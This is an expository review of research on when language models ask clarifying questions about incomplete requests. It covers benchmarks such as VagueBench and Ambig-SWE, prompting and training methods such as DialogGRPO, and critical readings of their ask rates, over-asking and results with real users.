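The instruction worked well for an elicitation prompt. It raised the ask rate on incomplete problems to about 50% and caused little over-asking. DeepSeek R1, which served as judge, rated 86% to 100% of the questions as addressing the missing information, depending on the model and the type of problem.

The models still did not ask about half of the incomplete problems, and they asked about missing premises less often when the original problem was harder. Some of these cases are not clear failures. One problem is to find how far a pentagon must turn before it coincides with its original position. The word "regular" was apparently removed, but most teachers would accept 72 degrees without a discussion of irregular pentagons.

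Huang and colleagues read the thinking of two models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Plus, in cases where the models didn't ask for clarification. When the question was missing a premise, the models recognised the need to ask in 19% to 28% of these cases but answered anyway. One model wrote "If I don't ask, I might give the wrong answer", drafted a clarification question, and then gave a final answer that ignored it.

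More often, the model tried to fill the gap itself. In 74% to 81% of the cases, it tried out possible values in its thinking, guessed what the problem's author had meant, or did both. These attempts take time, and with the instruction, all five models thought for 1.2 to 2.1 times as long when they failed to ask about a missing premise as they did on complete problems. When they did ask, they generally thought for less time than on complete problems.

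When the goal was missing, the two models invented one in at least 94% of the cases where they didn't ask. For example, one problem consisted only of the sentence "The problem must be solved without the use of a calculator." DeepSeek R1 made up a triangle, gave it coordinates, and correctly calculated its area as 17/2.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the models notice when a problem is incomplete but tend to solve it anyway. The cases in which a model drafted a question fit this conclusion well, but they are a minority. When a model tries several values for a missing number, it may have noticed the gap or may only be struggling with the problem. The judge was also told what was missing, which may have made it more likely to count vague doubts as recognition.

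Counting how often a model asks a question also treats all other responses as equally bad. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026), a later study of missing premises, separates five kinds of response: silently inventing the missing fact, stating an assumption, declining to answer, giving a conditional answer, and asking. It ranks asking and conditional answers above a generic refusal.

These distinctions matter in another example from Huang and colleagues. A user with a living room 6 metres long asks how many 60-centimetre tiles to buy. Claude 3.7 answered 10, which is enough for one row. Qwen3 said it would assume a square room and answered 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro calculated totals for two possible widths and asked for the actual width, while o3-mini only asked for the width. Huang and colleagues credit only o3-mini with asking, but Gemini's response would be at least as useful to the user.

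Training worked better than the instruction alone. Huang and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model on complete problems with correct answers and incomplete ones with clarifying questions. Given the same instruction, the trained model asked questions on 78% of the problems with a missing premise and at least 95% of those with a missing goal, but also on 4% to 13% of the complete ones. A version trained only on incomplete problems asked questions on every problem, including the complete ones. Adding DeepSeek R1's thinking to the mixed training examples lowered the rate of asking about missing premises to 57%, perhaps because the model also learned to work around gaps.

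### Naming the types of ambiguity

A more detailed instruction can tell the model what kinds of gap to look for. In *Clarifying Ambiguities* (2025), Tang, Soulier and Guigue described three kinds to Llama 3 8B: a search query may have several meanings, be too broad, or be narrower than what the user wants. They scored how similar in meaning the model's clarifying questions were to ones that people had written for the same queries.

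| Prompt | Similarity on Qulac | Similarity on ClariQ |
|---|---|---|
| Write a clarifying question | 77.9 | 79.3 |
| The same, with the types described | 77.0 | 78.8 |
| Explain the ambiguity first | 79.2 | 80.0 |
| Explain first which types apply | 80.6 | 82.0 |

Describing the types helped only when the model also had to work out which of them applied. Even then the gain was small, and its practical effect was smaller still. In one test, a simulated user answered the model's question and the researchers used the exchange to improve a web search. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of the results rose from 0.123 without a question to 0.232 with the plain prompt and 0.244 with the best prompt, so nearly all the benefit came from asking any question at all. Every prompt in this study told the model to ask, so the study can't show whether knowing the types helps a model decide when to ask.

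Lee and colleagues tested whether Qwen2.5-14B could detect ambiguous questions. One prompt gave general instructions about ambiguity, while another described the researchers' own categories of ambiguity and had the model reason through them. They measured performance with F1, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 100. On factual questions without supporting text, both prompts scored about 45, below the 49.7 that calling every question ambiguous would have scored.

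The categories helped on a broader set that included real search queries, with supporting text where available. The score rose from 78.6 to 86.7 for ambiguous queries and from 78.2 to 88.2 for clear ones. But about two thirds of the ambiguous queries are visibly defective, like the fragment "where is the". With the categories, the model scored 96 on these and only 59 on queries like the capital of Georgia, where it has to know that a second reading exists. The step-by-step reasoning may also explain some of the gain, since the general prompt didn't ask for any.

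### Listing possible gaps first

Another approach is to have the model list what is missing before it decides whether it can answer. *Reverse Thinking Enhances Missing Information Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes working backwards from the goal to everything it requires. For the living room, the model would work back from the number of tiles to the floor area, then to the width the user left out.

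A model told to look for gaps will often find one that isn't there. Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Knowing What's Missing*, give the example of a question about how much Metallica earned from their 2004 tour. The passage states that the band's 2004 earnings rose to $43.1 million thanks to the tour. The model classified the passage as sufficient in one run and as insufficient in another, on the grounds that it didn't state how much of the money came solely from the tour.

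The identify-then-verify method therefore adds a check. Llama 3.1 8B writes five descriptions of what is missing, and a program selects the one most similar to the others. GPT-4o then searches the passage for the supposedly missing information. If GPT-4o finds it, the method classifies the passage as sufficient. The table compares this method's accuracy with that of asking GPT-4o directly whether the passage is sufficient.

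| Test | Direct question | Identify-then-verify |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| MuSiQue-Full | 59.5% | 72.1% |
| BBC | 63.9% | 78.8% |
| Reddit | 59.5% | 69.7% |
| SQuAD v2 | 82.9% | 69.5% |
| FaithEval | 78.1% | 57.6% |

The method did best on questions that require several steps or some inference, and badly on the last two tests, which require the text to state the answer explicitly. One FaithEval question is about what teachers are at high risk of. The passage lists stress as an occupational hazard, and GPT-4o accepted that as an answer. The test's makers had labelled the passage insufficient because they had removed a sentence about burnout.

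When Jain and Garimella told GPT-4o to accept only explicit matches, accuracy rose to 84.1% on SQuAD v2 and 90.2% on FaithEval. The FaithEval figure is less impressive because they used only questions that the passage could not answer, so a stricter check, which judges more passages insufficient, could only raise accuracy.

The method was built to judge documents and would be of limited use for deciding what to ask a user. GPT-4o could avoid a needless question by checking whether the request already includes the room's width. But if the width is missing, the check can't show whether the user would rather supply it or get a price per square metre and work out the rest themselves.

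## VagueBench: an instruction to ask, tested on vague user requests

Most requests to an assistant, such as those for a restaurant tip or help with a text, are less precise than a maths problem or a trivia question. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models ask clarifying questions about such requests. Its benchmark, VagueBench, appeared in November 2026 and also contains complete requests as controls.

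### Turning complete requests into vague ones

Zhang and colleagues started with more than 100,000 requests to a commercial AI assistant, all from users who had agreed to research use. They discarded requests that were unsafe, depended on earlier messages, or lacked the detail a competent assistant would need to answer well without asking questions. This left 4,930 requests, or about 5%.

Language models then listed the goals and details in each request, on average 1.36 goals and 4.63 details. In the paper's example, "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications," the goal is a summary, and the details are the five bullet points and the focus on economics. A model then wrote two vague versions of each complete request.

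| Version | Example | Goals and details still stated, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Goal vague | "Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications" | 77.0% |
| Fully vague | "Help me work on this article" | 18.7% |

The advantage of this method is that the researchers know exactly what is missing. But the missing detail can be easy to guess. In the first example, five bullet points on an article's economic implications are almost certainly a summary, and most people would write one without asking.

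Two graduate students checked 100 of the vague requests. Each judged that at least 96% of the goal-vague requests and all of the fully vague ones called for a clarifying question. However, they saw the complete request next to the vague one, which makes the missing information seem more important. Only a language model checked that the complete requests needed no question.

### The simulated user and the three measures

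The simulated user is the model GLM-5.1, which has the complete request and a table of the withheld items. In one example, the tested model sees only "Palo Alto Japanese food". The complete request also specifies a location near University Avenue, a business dinner, a budget of around $120 per person, and a private room. The simulated user reveals only the items the tested model asks about, but one question can cover several, such as price and occasion. A question that matches none of the withheld items gets a reply like "you decide for me". The conversation ends when the tested model answers, when it has recovered every item, or after ten turns.

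The ask rate, one of three things VagueBench measures, depends only on the model's first response. If that response answers the request and then adds a question, it counts as an answer.

Items recovered per turn is the number of withheld goals and details the model obtains, divided by the number of turns in which it asks questions. It covers only conversations in which the model asked something.

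Answer coverage compares the final answer with the goals and details of the complete request:

coverage = 2PR / (P + R)

R is the share of the listed goals and details that the answer addresses. P is the share of the goals and details in the answer that are on the list. Suppose the list has five items, and the answer addresses three of them and assumes one requirement the user never had. Then R is 3/5, P is 3/4 and coverage is 0.67. An omission lowers R and a wrong assumption lowers P. An answer that recommends restaurants at three different prices would probably have a lower P too, because two of the prices are not on the list.

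### How often models ask by default

The test set has 250 complete requests and two vague versions of each. Seven models received the vague requests with only the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant."

| Model | Ask rate, goal vague | Ask rate, fully vague | Coverage, goal vague | Coverage, fully vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% | 0.60 | 0.52 |
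| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.0% | 3.6% | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.2% | 1.6% | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8% | 1.2% | 0.50 | 0.35 |

No model asked a clarifying question in response to more than 10.8% of either kind of vague request. The three commercial models asked somewhat more often than most of the open ones, but even GPT-5.4 answered nine out of ten requests as bare as "Palo Alto Japanese food" without asking anything first. The true rates are probably a little higher, since the measure doesn't count questions that follow an answer.

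Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) found similar rates for research agents, which are models that search the web and write long reports. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, they removed details from research questions before giving them to the agents. GPT-5.4 asked for clarification on 12.6% to 18.1% of the questions with the most detail removed, depending on the question collection, and on at most 9.5% of those missing only one kind of detail.

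### What the instruction changed

Zhang and colleagues tried an elicitation prompt on one model, Qwen3.5-27B. They added this sentence to the system prompt: "When you think it is necessary, you may ask the user a question." The prompt also limited the model to one question at a time.

With the instruction to ask, the model's ask rate rose from 1.6% to 38.4% on goal-vague requests and from 2.0% to 47.2% on fully vague ones. It also rose from 1.6% to 42.8% on complete requests, so the model asked more often when nothing was missing than when only the goal was vague.

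With 250 requests of each kind, that difference of 4.4 points could be chance. Overall, the model asked about 42.8% of the vague requests (214 of 500) and 42.8% of the complete ones (107 of 250). Two thirds of its questions concerned vague requests, the same precision it would have had if it had picked requests at random.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the ability to ask clarifying questions is in the weights and that training has suppressed it. The result supports this for asking itself, since a one-sentence instruction produced hundreds of questions, but it provides no evidence of a suppressed ability to judge when a question is needed.

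The questions helped when a lot was missing. Coverage rose from 0.38 to 0.50 on fully vague requests, but only from 0.49 to 0.52 on goal-vague ones. Even on fully vague requests, the model recovered just 0.38 items per turn, so it needed more than two questions to recover one item. On complete requests, the model interrupted more than 40% of users with questions, and coverage rose only from 0.58 to 0.59.

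A similar instruction worked much better on maths problems, where Huang and colleagues saw models ask about roughly half of the incomplete problems and at most 8% of the complete ones. This is probably because a maths problem is complete once its answer is determined, whereas a restaurant request can always include more detail. The person looking for a restaurant in Palo Alto might have an allergy or need parking. Some of the questions about complete requests may therefore have been sensible, so 42.8% may overstate how often the model asked unnecessarily. Still, if the model was asking because details were missing, it should have asked far more often when most of them were absent, but it asked only slightly more often.

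Zhang and colleagues also tried Uncertainty of Thoughts, a method that uses extra computation to plan questions but leaves the weights unchanged. With it, the model asked more often but was hardly more selective, asking about 58.8% of goal-vague requests, 62.4% of fully vague ones and 56.4% of complete ones.

These results come from one mid-sized open model and one wording of the instruction. That wording permits the model to ask but doesn't explain when a question is necessary, and a more specific instruction might do better. Zhang and colleagues did not try the instruction on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 might respond differently because its asking already depended on how much information was missing. By default, it asked clarifying questions about 27 of the fully vague requests and only four of the goal-vague ones. It is unknown whether an instruction would preserve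 that difference.

### How DialogGRPO rewards a question

Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B to ask clarifying questions, using a reinforcement learning method they call DialogGRPO. Usually a conversation is scored only at the end, so it is unclear which questions helped. DialogGRPO rewards each question separately.

The method first maps out possible conversations. For each training request, GLM-5.1 proposes several questions. It can see the withheld items, but the model in training cannot. The simulated user replies to each question, a program records which items the reply reveals, and GLM-5.1 then proposes further questions. The method treats two conversations as having reached the same point if they have revealed the same items, even in a different order.

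Each question then earns an immediate reward and a later value:

reward = α × (new items revealed, up to a cap) + later value

The method estimates a question's later value by sampling several continuations of the conversation after the question and averaging their results. Each result is the conversation's final coverage minus a small penalty λ for every question asked. A question that reveals nothing gets the average later value of the questions at that point, minus λ for the wasted turn.

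Next, the method subtracts the average reward of the alternatives at the same point from each question's reward and divides by the standard deviation to get the question's advantage A. The model then learns to reproduce all the questions, each weighted in proportion to exp(A/β), where β controls how strongly the better questions dominate.

The restaurant request can serve as an illustration, with invented values of 0.1 for α, 0.05 for λ and 1 for β.

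| Question | New items | Immediate reward | Later value | Total | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the occasion, and what is your budget? | 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 3.8 |
| Which part of town? | 1 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| Do you like green tea? | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.3 |

Training would reinforce the first question about eleven times as strongly as the third. A question's later value matters because the question can reveal one item without leading to any others. When Zhang and colleagues removed later value from the reward, coverage fell by 0.06 to 0.07. Removing the immediate reward mainly lowered the number of items recovered per turn, by up to 0.08.

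### Results of the training

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues also trained the model simply to imitate the highest-scoring conversations.

| Qwen3.5-27B | Ask rate, goal vague | Ask rate, fully vague | Ask rate, complete | Coverage, goal vague | Coverage, fully vague | Coverage, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Instruction to ask | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
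| Imitation | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| DialogGRPO | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

DialogGRPO made the model ask selectively, which the instruction had failed to do. After DialogGRPO, 97% of the model's questions concerned vague requests, compared with 67% under the instruction. Its questions were also better, and it recovered 0.76 items per turn on goal-vague requests and 0.87 on fully vague ones. The model's scores on six tests of general ability did not fall. DialogGRPO also worked on Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 8B.

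Zhang and colleagues attribute the low rate of over-asking to the comparison between questions, which they argue discourages asking when every possible question would bring in little. Their formula doesn't have this effect. When all the questions at some point earn the same reward, each has an advantage of zero and a weight of exp(0) = 1, so the model still learns to reproduce them. Imitation, which doesn't compare questions, led to an over-asking rate almost as low, at 6.4%. The model more likely learned when to stop from training conversations that end in an answer once nothing important is missing. If so, examples with known gaps matter more than the details of the reward.

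Coverage rose by 0.16 on complete requests, where the trained model asked almost nothing, and by 0.15 on goal-vague requests. Much of the improvement on goal-vague requests may therefore have come from answers that stick more closely to what the user wrote, rather than from the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.60 on goal-vague requests while asking about fewer than one in ten, which again suggests that a vague goal is often easy to guess. On fully vague requests, the trained model's coverage rose by 0.29, so asking probably did help there.

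The training and test requests came from the same service, and the same procedure made them vague. On AmbigQA, which includes questions that look complete but have several readings, the trained Qwen model asked for clarification on 16.3% of the ambiguous questions, up from 1.1%, and the trained Gemma model did so on about 34.4%. The reported scores imply that roughly two thirds of their clarifying questions concerned ambiguous cases. In Su and Cardie's sample from AmbigQA, 57.5% of the questions were ambiguous, so the models did only a little better than chance at choosing where to ask.

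### Two other ways to train a model to ask

DialogGRPO needs requests with known gaps. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, avoid this by looking for requests on which models disagree. Five models answer the same request, a program groups the answers by meaning, and the method computes the entropy

E = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If all five answers agree, E is zero. The method marks a request as probably needing a question if E is at least 0.45. With natural logarithms, four matching answers and one different one already give 0.50, so a single dissenting model is enough. Models can also disagree about a perfectly clear request for a poem, and for this reason another model judges whether the request is complete and a further one settles conflicts. The method then selects the question whose answer would reduce the disagreement most.

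Yang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights on about 10,000 examples made this way. On CLAMBER, a general test of clarification, its decisions about whether to ask were correct 65.2% of the time, compared with 53% to 62% for models without this training. This is a modest improvement for a yes-or-no decision.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) trained an assistant on image requests with between 1 and 15 details hidden, rewarding it for the share of those details it recovered. With one question allowed per hidden detail, training raised that share from 27.7% to 78.2%. When the models could not ask questions, the trained one recovered 13.6% and the untrained one 14.8%, so the gain came from the questions. The same control would have been useful for DialogGRPO.

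Every request in that test lacked something, so the test could not measure over-asking. It did show that deciding when to stop asking is hard. When the trained models could choose how many questions to ask, they usually stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less.

### Real users and the simulated one

The simulated user in VagueBench answers every relevant question truthfully and immediately. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results are probably an upper bound, because real people give partial answers, change the subject or refuse to elaborate.

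Pranav M R and colleagues had 76 people try their assistant. Each participant looked at a picture, described it and answered the assistant's questions for as long as they liked. They answered an average of 2.81 questions per picture with the trained assistant and 4.90 with the untrained one, and the trained assistant's final descriptions and images were closer to the original. Training with a simulated user can therefore help real people. But these participants were paid and could earn a bonus for good results. They could also see the picture they were describing, whereas someone planning a dinner may not know what they want until they see some options.

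Users may not answer clarifying questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), only 1 of 10 participants directly answered the questions asked by one version of a health assistant. Participants said they did not always notice the questions or think them essential. With two other versions, nearly everyone answered.

The requests are also a narrow sample. They are all in English and come from one service. About 80% ask for information, advice or analysis, and only 1.5% ask the assistant to carry out a task. It is also unclear how common such vague requests are. Zhang and colleagues report that over half of 5,000 real requests lacked critical information. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, put the share at about 23% for 600 requests to another assistant. They used a language model to classify the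 requests, and what counts as too vague is largely a matter of judgement.

### Questions or stated assumptions

VagueBench doesn't distinguish silent guesses from more useful ways of answering an incomplete request. A model can hedge by covering several possibilities, though Herlihy and colleagues note that this makes the answer long. It can also state its assumption, for example by recommending a restaurant "assuming you want to spend about $50".

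Wen and colleagues counted stated assumptions separately from clarifying questions. On the research questions with the most detail removed, GPT-5.4 stated an assumption in 7.6% to 32.6% of responses, depending on the collection of questions, and gave no indication that information was missing in 54.7% to 74.3%. When it failed to ask, it usually guessed without saying so.

In three of four comparisons across the agents tested, the reports with stated assumptions also lost more quality than those in which the agent showed no awareness of a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents recognised mainly the more serious gaps, which would have damaged the reports whether or not the agent stated an assumption, so the result doesn't mean that stating an assumption does harm.

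Users seem to like being asked questions. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people make everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, with an assistant's help. For half of the participants, the assistant asked two questions before answering. This group was more satisfied than the other (5.3 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale) and felt that the assistant understood their needs better.

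People whose assistant had asked questions also spent less time reviewing an answer, 55 seconds compared with 81 for the others. The researchers had planted errors in two of every three answers, such as a lock that would arrive after the user's deadline. People whose assistant had asked questions accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39% for the others. They accepted 60% when the error concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it concerned something else. This may be partly because their answers fit their preferences better, since the program chose at random for people whose assistant had not asked.

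The alternative to asking in that experiment was an answer that assumed the user's preferences without saying so. Zheng and colleagues did not test an answer that stated its assumptions and invited correction, so the experiment can't show whether people would have liked such an answer as much as being asked, or checked it more carefully.

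## Ambig-SWE: three strengths of encouragement for coding agents

The VagueBench experiment tested one model with one wording of the instruction to ask clarifying questions. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested three increasingly insistent wordings on six models that repair software. More insistent wording made some models better at asking only when something was missing, made others worse, and had no effect on one.

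### A full and a shortened version of each issue

The tasks come from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues (bug reports and requests for changes) from 12 open-source Python projects. Human reviewers had judged that each issue contained enough information to work from. The models worked as coding agents, so they could read and edit the project's files and run programs. Automated tests checked whether their changes worked.

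GPT-4o shortened every issue, keeping a description of the general problem but leaving out the details needed to solve it. For example, one shortened issue describes a method that fails on a certain kind of input but doesn't name the method. GPT-4o also simulated a user who had the full issue, the developers' discussion of it and a list of the files that needed changing. The simulated user answered only from this material, and replied "I don't have that information" when the answer wasn't there.

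On average, the shortened versions kept only about 18% of the original words. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that naturally vague issues contain more concrete details than these do, such as error messages and snippets of code. The gaps in this test should therefore be easier to notice than most gaps in practice.

The researchers ran two separate experiments on these issues. In one, the models could choose whether to ask questions, and the researchers recorded when they did. In the other, the models had to ask, and the researchers counted how many issues the models then fixed.

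### Optional questions under three wordings

In the optional experiment, the models received some issues in full and others shortened, along with one of three instructions:

- **Neutral:** ask if anything is unclear or lacks critical details, and otherwise go ahead "without asking unnecessary questions".
- **Moderate:** check for missing information before starting, and "only skip asking questions when you are absolutely sure all details are complete".
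- **Strong:** success depends on having all the relevant details, "even minor ambiguities can affect the outcome", and questions are avoidable only with 100% certainty.

A false positive is a question about a full issue, and a false negative is a shortened issue that the model didn't ask about. With equal numbers of both versions,

accuracy = 1 − (false positive rate + false negative rate) / 2.

Under the strong wording, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions on about 3% of the full issues and failed to ask on about 18% of the shortened ones, for an accuracy of about 0.89. A model that always asks or never asks scores 0.5. Each pair of percentages in the table gives the ask rate on shortened issues first, then on full ones.

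| Model | Accuracy: neutral | Moderate | Strong | Ask rates: neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 56% / 8% | 58% / 10% | 82% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 19% / 0% | 91% / 24% | 90% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 3% / 0% | 10% / 2% | 34% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 69% / 30% | 17% / 8% | 6% / 4% |
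| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 43% / 46% | 91% / 95% | 94% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

No wording was best for every model. The moderate wording worked best for Sonnet 3.5, but it gave Sonnet 4 no advantage over the neutral wording and made DeepSeek-v2 perform much worse.

### Why the same wording helps one model and harms another

Encouragement usually makes a model more likely to ask clarifying questions. Whether that helps depends on how reluctant the model was to begin with and whether it can tell complete issues from incomplete ones.

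Claude Sonnet 3.5 rarely asked questions under the neutral wording. The moderate wording raised its ask rate by 72 percentage points on shortened issues and by only 24 on full ones, so accuracy rose. It now asked about 91% of the shortened issues, which left almost no room for improvement there. The strong wording added questions only about full issues, so accuracy fell. Haiku 3.5 still failed to ask about two thirds of the shortened issues under the strong wording, so even more encouragement might have helped.

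Llama 3.1 70B couldn't tell the two versions apart. The moderate wording doubled how often it asked questions on both, and accuracy stayed near 0.5. Similarly, on VagueBench, the instruction made Qwen3.5-27B ask about complete and vague requests equally often.

A change in how readily the models ask questions can't explain the other results. Under the strong wording, Sonnet 4 asked about more of the shortened issues and fewer of the full ones, so it became more selective as well as more willing to ask. Vijayvargiya and colleagues think the Sonnet models do well because they follow instructions better. DeepSeek-v2 asked less with each increase in encouragement.

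That decline may be partly because the researchers counted only questions asked in the first three turns. An instruction to check carefully for missing information could lead a model to read the code first, so its questions might come too late to count. Nobody has tested this explanation for DeepSeek-v2. The cut-off may also have excluded some of the Sonnet models' questions, since those models tended to explore the code before asking.

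The wordings also differ in more than strength. For example, only the neutral one warns against unnecessary questions. Because the researchers tried only one version of each, a particular phrase could cause an effect that looks like the result of stronger encouragement.

The prompt's wording is less likely to explain why Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question. Vijayvargiya and colleagues describe the model as following a fixed routine for this kind of task. Agents normally work alone on SWE-Bench, a well-known benchmark, and training on similar tasks may have taught the model never to stop for questions.

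### How much the answers restored

In the compulsory experiment, the researchers shortened every issue. The prompt said that the user had helpful details and instructed the model to ask for them in at most three exchanges. Because models no longer had to notice that something was missing, the experiment tested how well they used the answers. Despite the instruction, Qwen 3 Coder often skipped the questions until the researchers added a separate step in which it could write only questions.

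The answers helped all six models. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full issues, Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 up to 80%, DeepSeek-v2 59% and Llama 54%. The remaining gap was statistically significant for every model.

These percentages make the questions look more valuable than they were, because a model can fix some shortened issues without asking anything. *Ambig-SWE* at one point describes the 80% as a share of the lost performance, but it is a share of the performance with full information. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) has figures showing how much this matters. In that study, one model wrote questions about 250 incomplete issues, GPT-5 played the user, and a separate coding agent then tried to fix the issues with the answers in its prompt.

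| Source of the questions | Issues fixed | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Clariti, a small model trained to ask | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| No questions, full issue supplied | 41.6% | 0 |

The agent reached 54% of its full-information level without asking questions and 88% with Clariti's questions, so the questions recovered 75% of the performance lost to the missing details. Clariti's lead over GPT-5 is three issues, which could easily be chance. Its main advantage is that it needed 41% fewer questions.

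### What made a question useful

In *Ambig-SWE*, the Claude Sonnet models usually read the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. The researchers estimated how much information each model obtained by comparing the meaning of the text before and after the user's answers. Sonnet 4 obtained nearly as much as Qwen 3 Coder (0.171 against 0.179) while asking 4.0 questions per issue to Qwen's 6.0. Qwen and DeepSeek tended to ask immediately, including about things they could have found in the code.

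The location of a fault is one such thing. DeepSeek obtained the names of the relevant files in 31% of issues and fixed 13.2% of those, compared with 4.6% of the rest. Sonnet 4 obtained them in only 12% of issues and did well without them, fixing 60.8% of issues without the names and 67.2% with them. Qwen did slightly worse when it had the file names, and often searched the code for them anyway. The issues where a model obtained the names differ from those where it didn't, so some of the differences may come from which issues led a model to ask.

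A question is also useful only if the user can answer it. Llama asked whether there were any known workarounds, and the simulated user didn't know. DeepSeek often asked about technical implementation details the user didn't know. Sonnet 3.5 asked which method was failing, and the user could name it.

*Asking What Matters* counts a question as answerable if the full issue contains the answer and the shortened one doesn't. By this standard, only about 37% of the questions from GPT-5 and Clariti were answerable. A user can paste an error message or give a Python version, but few could describe the order in which a program's internal components run. The standard is somewhat strict, since a real user could also run a command and report the result.

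Answerable questions aren't enough, however. An early version of Clariti had a slightly higher share of them, at 38%, but asked only 1.5 questions per issue and raised the success rate to just 24.2%. The subject of the questions probably matters too. Information about the error had the strongest association with a successful repair, although the estimates were too uncertain for a firm ranking. In the final version of Clariti, 26% of questions were about errors, compared with 10% for GPT-5.

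### More questions do not guarantee better software

All the models in *Ambig-SWE* date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. Several larger tests from 2026 cover newer agents, but most of these tests don't vary the instruction to ask questions.

*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) gave eleven agents the same encouragement to ask clarifying questions about 2,250 short programming tasks. Each task lacked its goal or a technical requirement, or contained a vague term. GPT-5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing requirements, after 1.5 turns on average, while CodeLlama-70B recovered 39%. GPT-5 recovered 75% in OpenAI's Codex software but only 40% in Aider, another coding tool. The effect of an instruction seems to depend heavily on what surrounds it, as with Jo's car wash prompt.

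*ClarEval* also reports that GPT-4o solved 8.9% of the ambiguous tasks and 89.0% of the same tasks after clarification. This gap is weak evidence about ordinary programming requests, because the researchers kept only tasks that nobody could solve without making assumptions. The test also can't measure over-asking, because it has no fully specified tasks as controls. *LHAW* (2026), which tests longer tasks, at least flags questions about information already given in the task.

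Coding agents can recover most of the missing requirements and still fail most of the tests. In *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), agents had to build 480 software projects from short, vague descriptions and could ask up to 16 questions per project. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, recovered 69.6% of the hidden requirements but passed 38.2% of the test cases. GPT-5.5 recovered more of the requirements (73.7%) but passed slightly fewer test cases.

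Peng and colleagues then varied how many questions GLM-5.1 could ask on 50 smaller projects. It passed 22.9% of cases with a limit of 8 questions, 37.4% with 16 and 34.4% with 24. The drop between 16 and 24 could be chance, but the higher limit clearly brought no large benefit, even though the model recovered more requirements.

Giving the agent examples it could run helped far more. GLM-5.1 could already get examples of correct inputs and outputs by asking the simulated user. When Peng and colleagues put the same examples into the project as runnable files, GLM-5.1's score rose from 37.4% to 61.8%, although it recovered slightly fewer requirements through questions. The files let the agent check its work as it went along, whereas answers in a conversation are easier to forget or misapply.

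Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, likewise found that better questioning didn't necessarily lead to better requirement documents. When they varied the simulated user, conversations with an expert user were short and efficient, while those with a vague user were longer and yielded little. The cooperative user in *Ambig-SWE* may therefore make asking look more productive than it would be with many real people.

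### Changing how the agent decides to ask

Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, divided the work between two agents instead of varying the strength of the encouragement. One agent repaired the software while the other watched its progress for signs of missing information. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair fixed 69.4% of shortened SWE-Bench issues, compared with 61.2% for a single agent doing both jobs.

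Daniel Vaughan's summary of the study for programmers, *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), reports that Sonnet 4.5 fixed 54.8% of the shortened issues without asking and 70.4% of the full ones. The pair therefore recovered nearly all the lost performance. It asked questions on 68.8% of the issues.

Judging by the percentages, the pair asked nothing about 156 of the 500 issues and fixed 120 of them, while the agent that could not ask fixed 121 of the same issues. On the other 344, the pair fixed 227 and the agent that could not ask fixed 153. The pair therefore asked questions where they were needed, and the second agent seems to have helped only by prompting those questions.

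This is a more practical kind of selectivity than the one *Ambig-SWE* measured. All 500 issues lacked details, so the *Ambig-SWE* standard would count every issue the pair didn't ask about as an error, yet the pair lost almost nothing by not asking. The experiment included no complete issues, so it doesn't show how often the pair would interrupt a user who had already supplied every detail.

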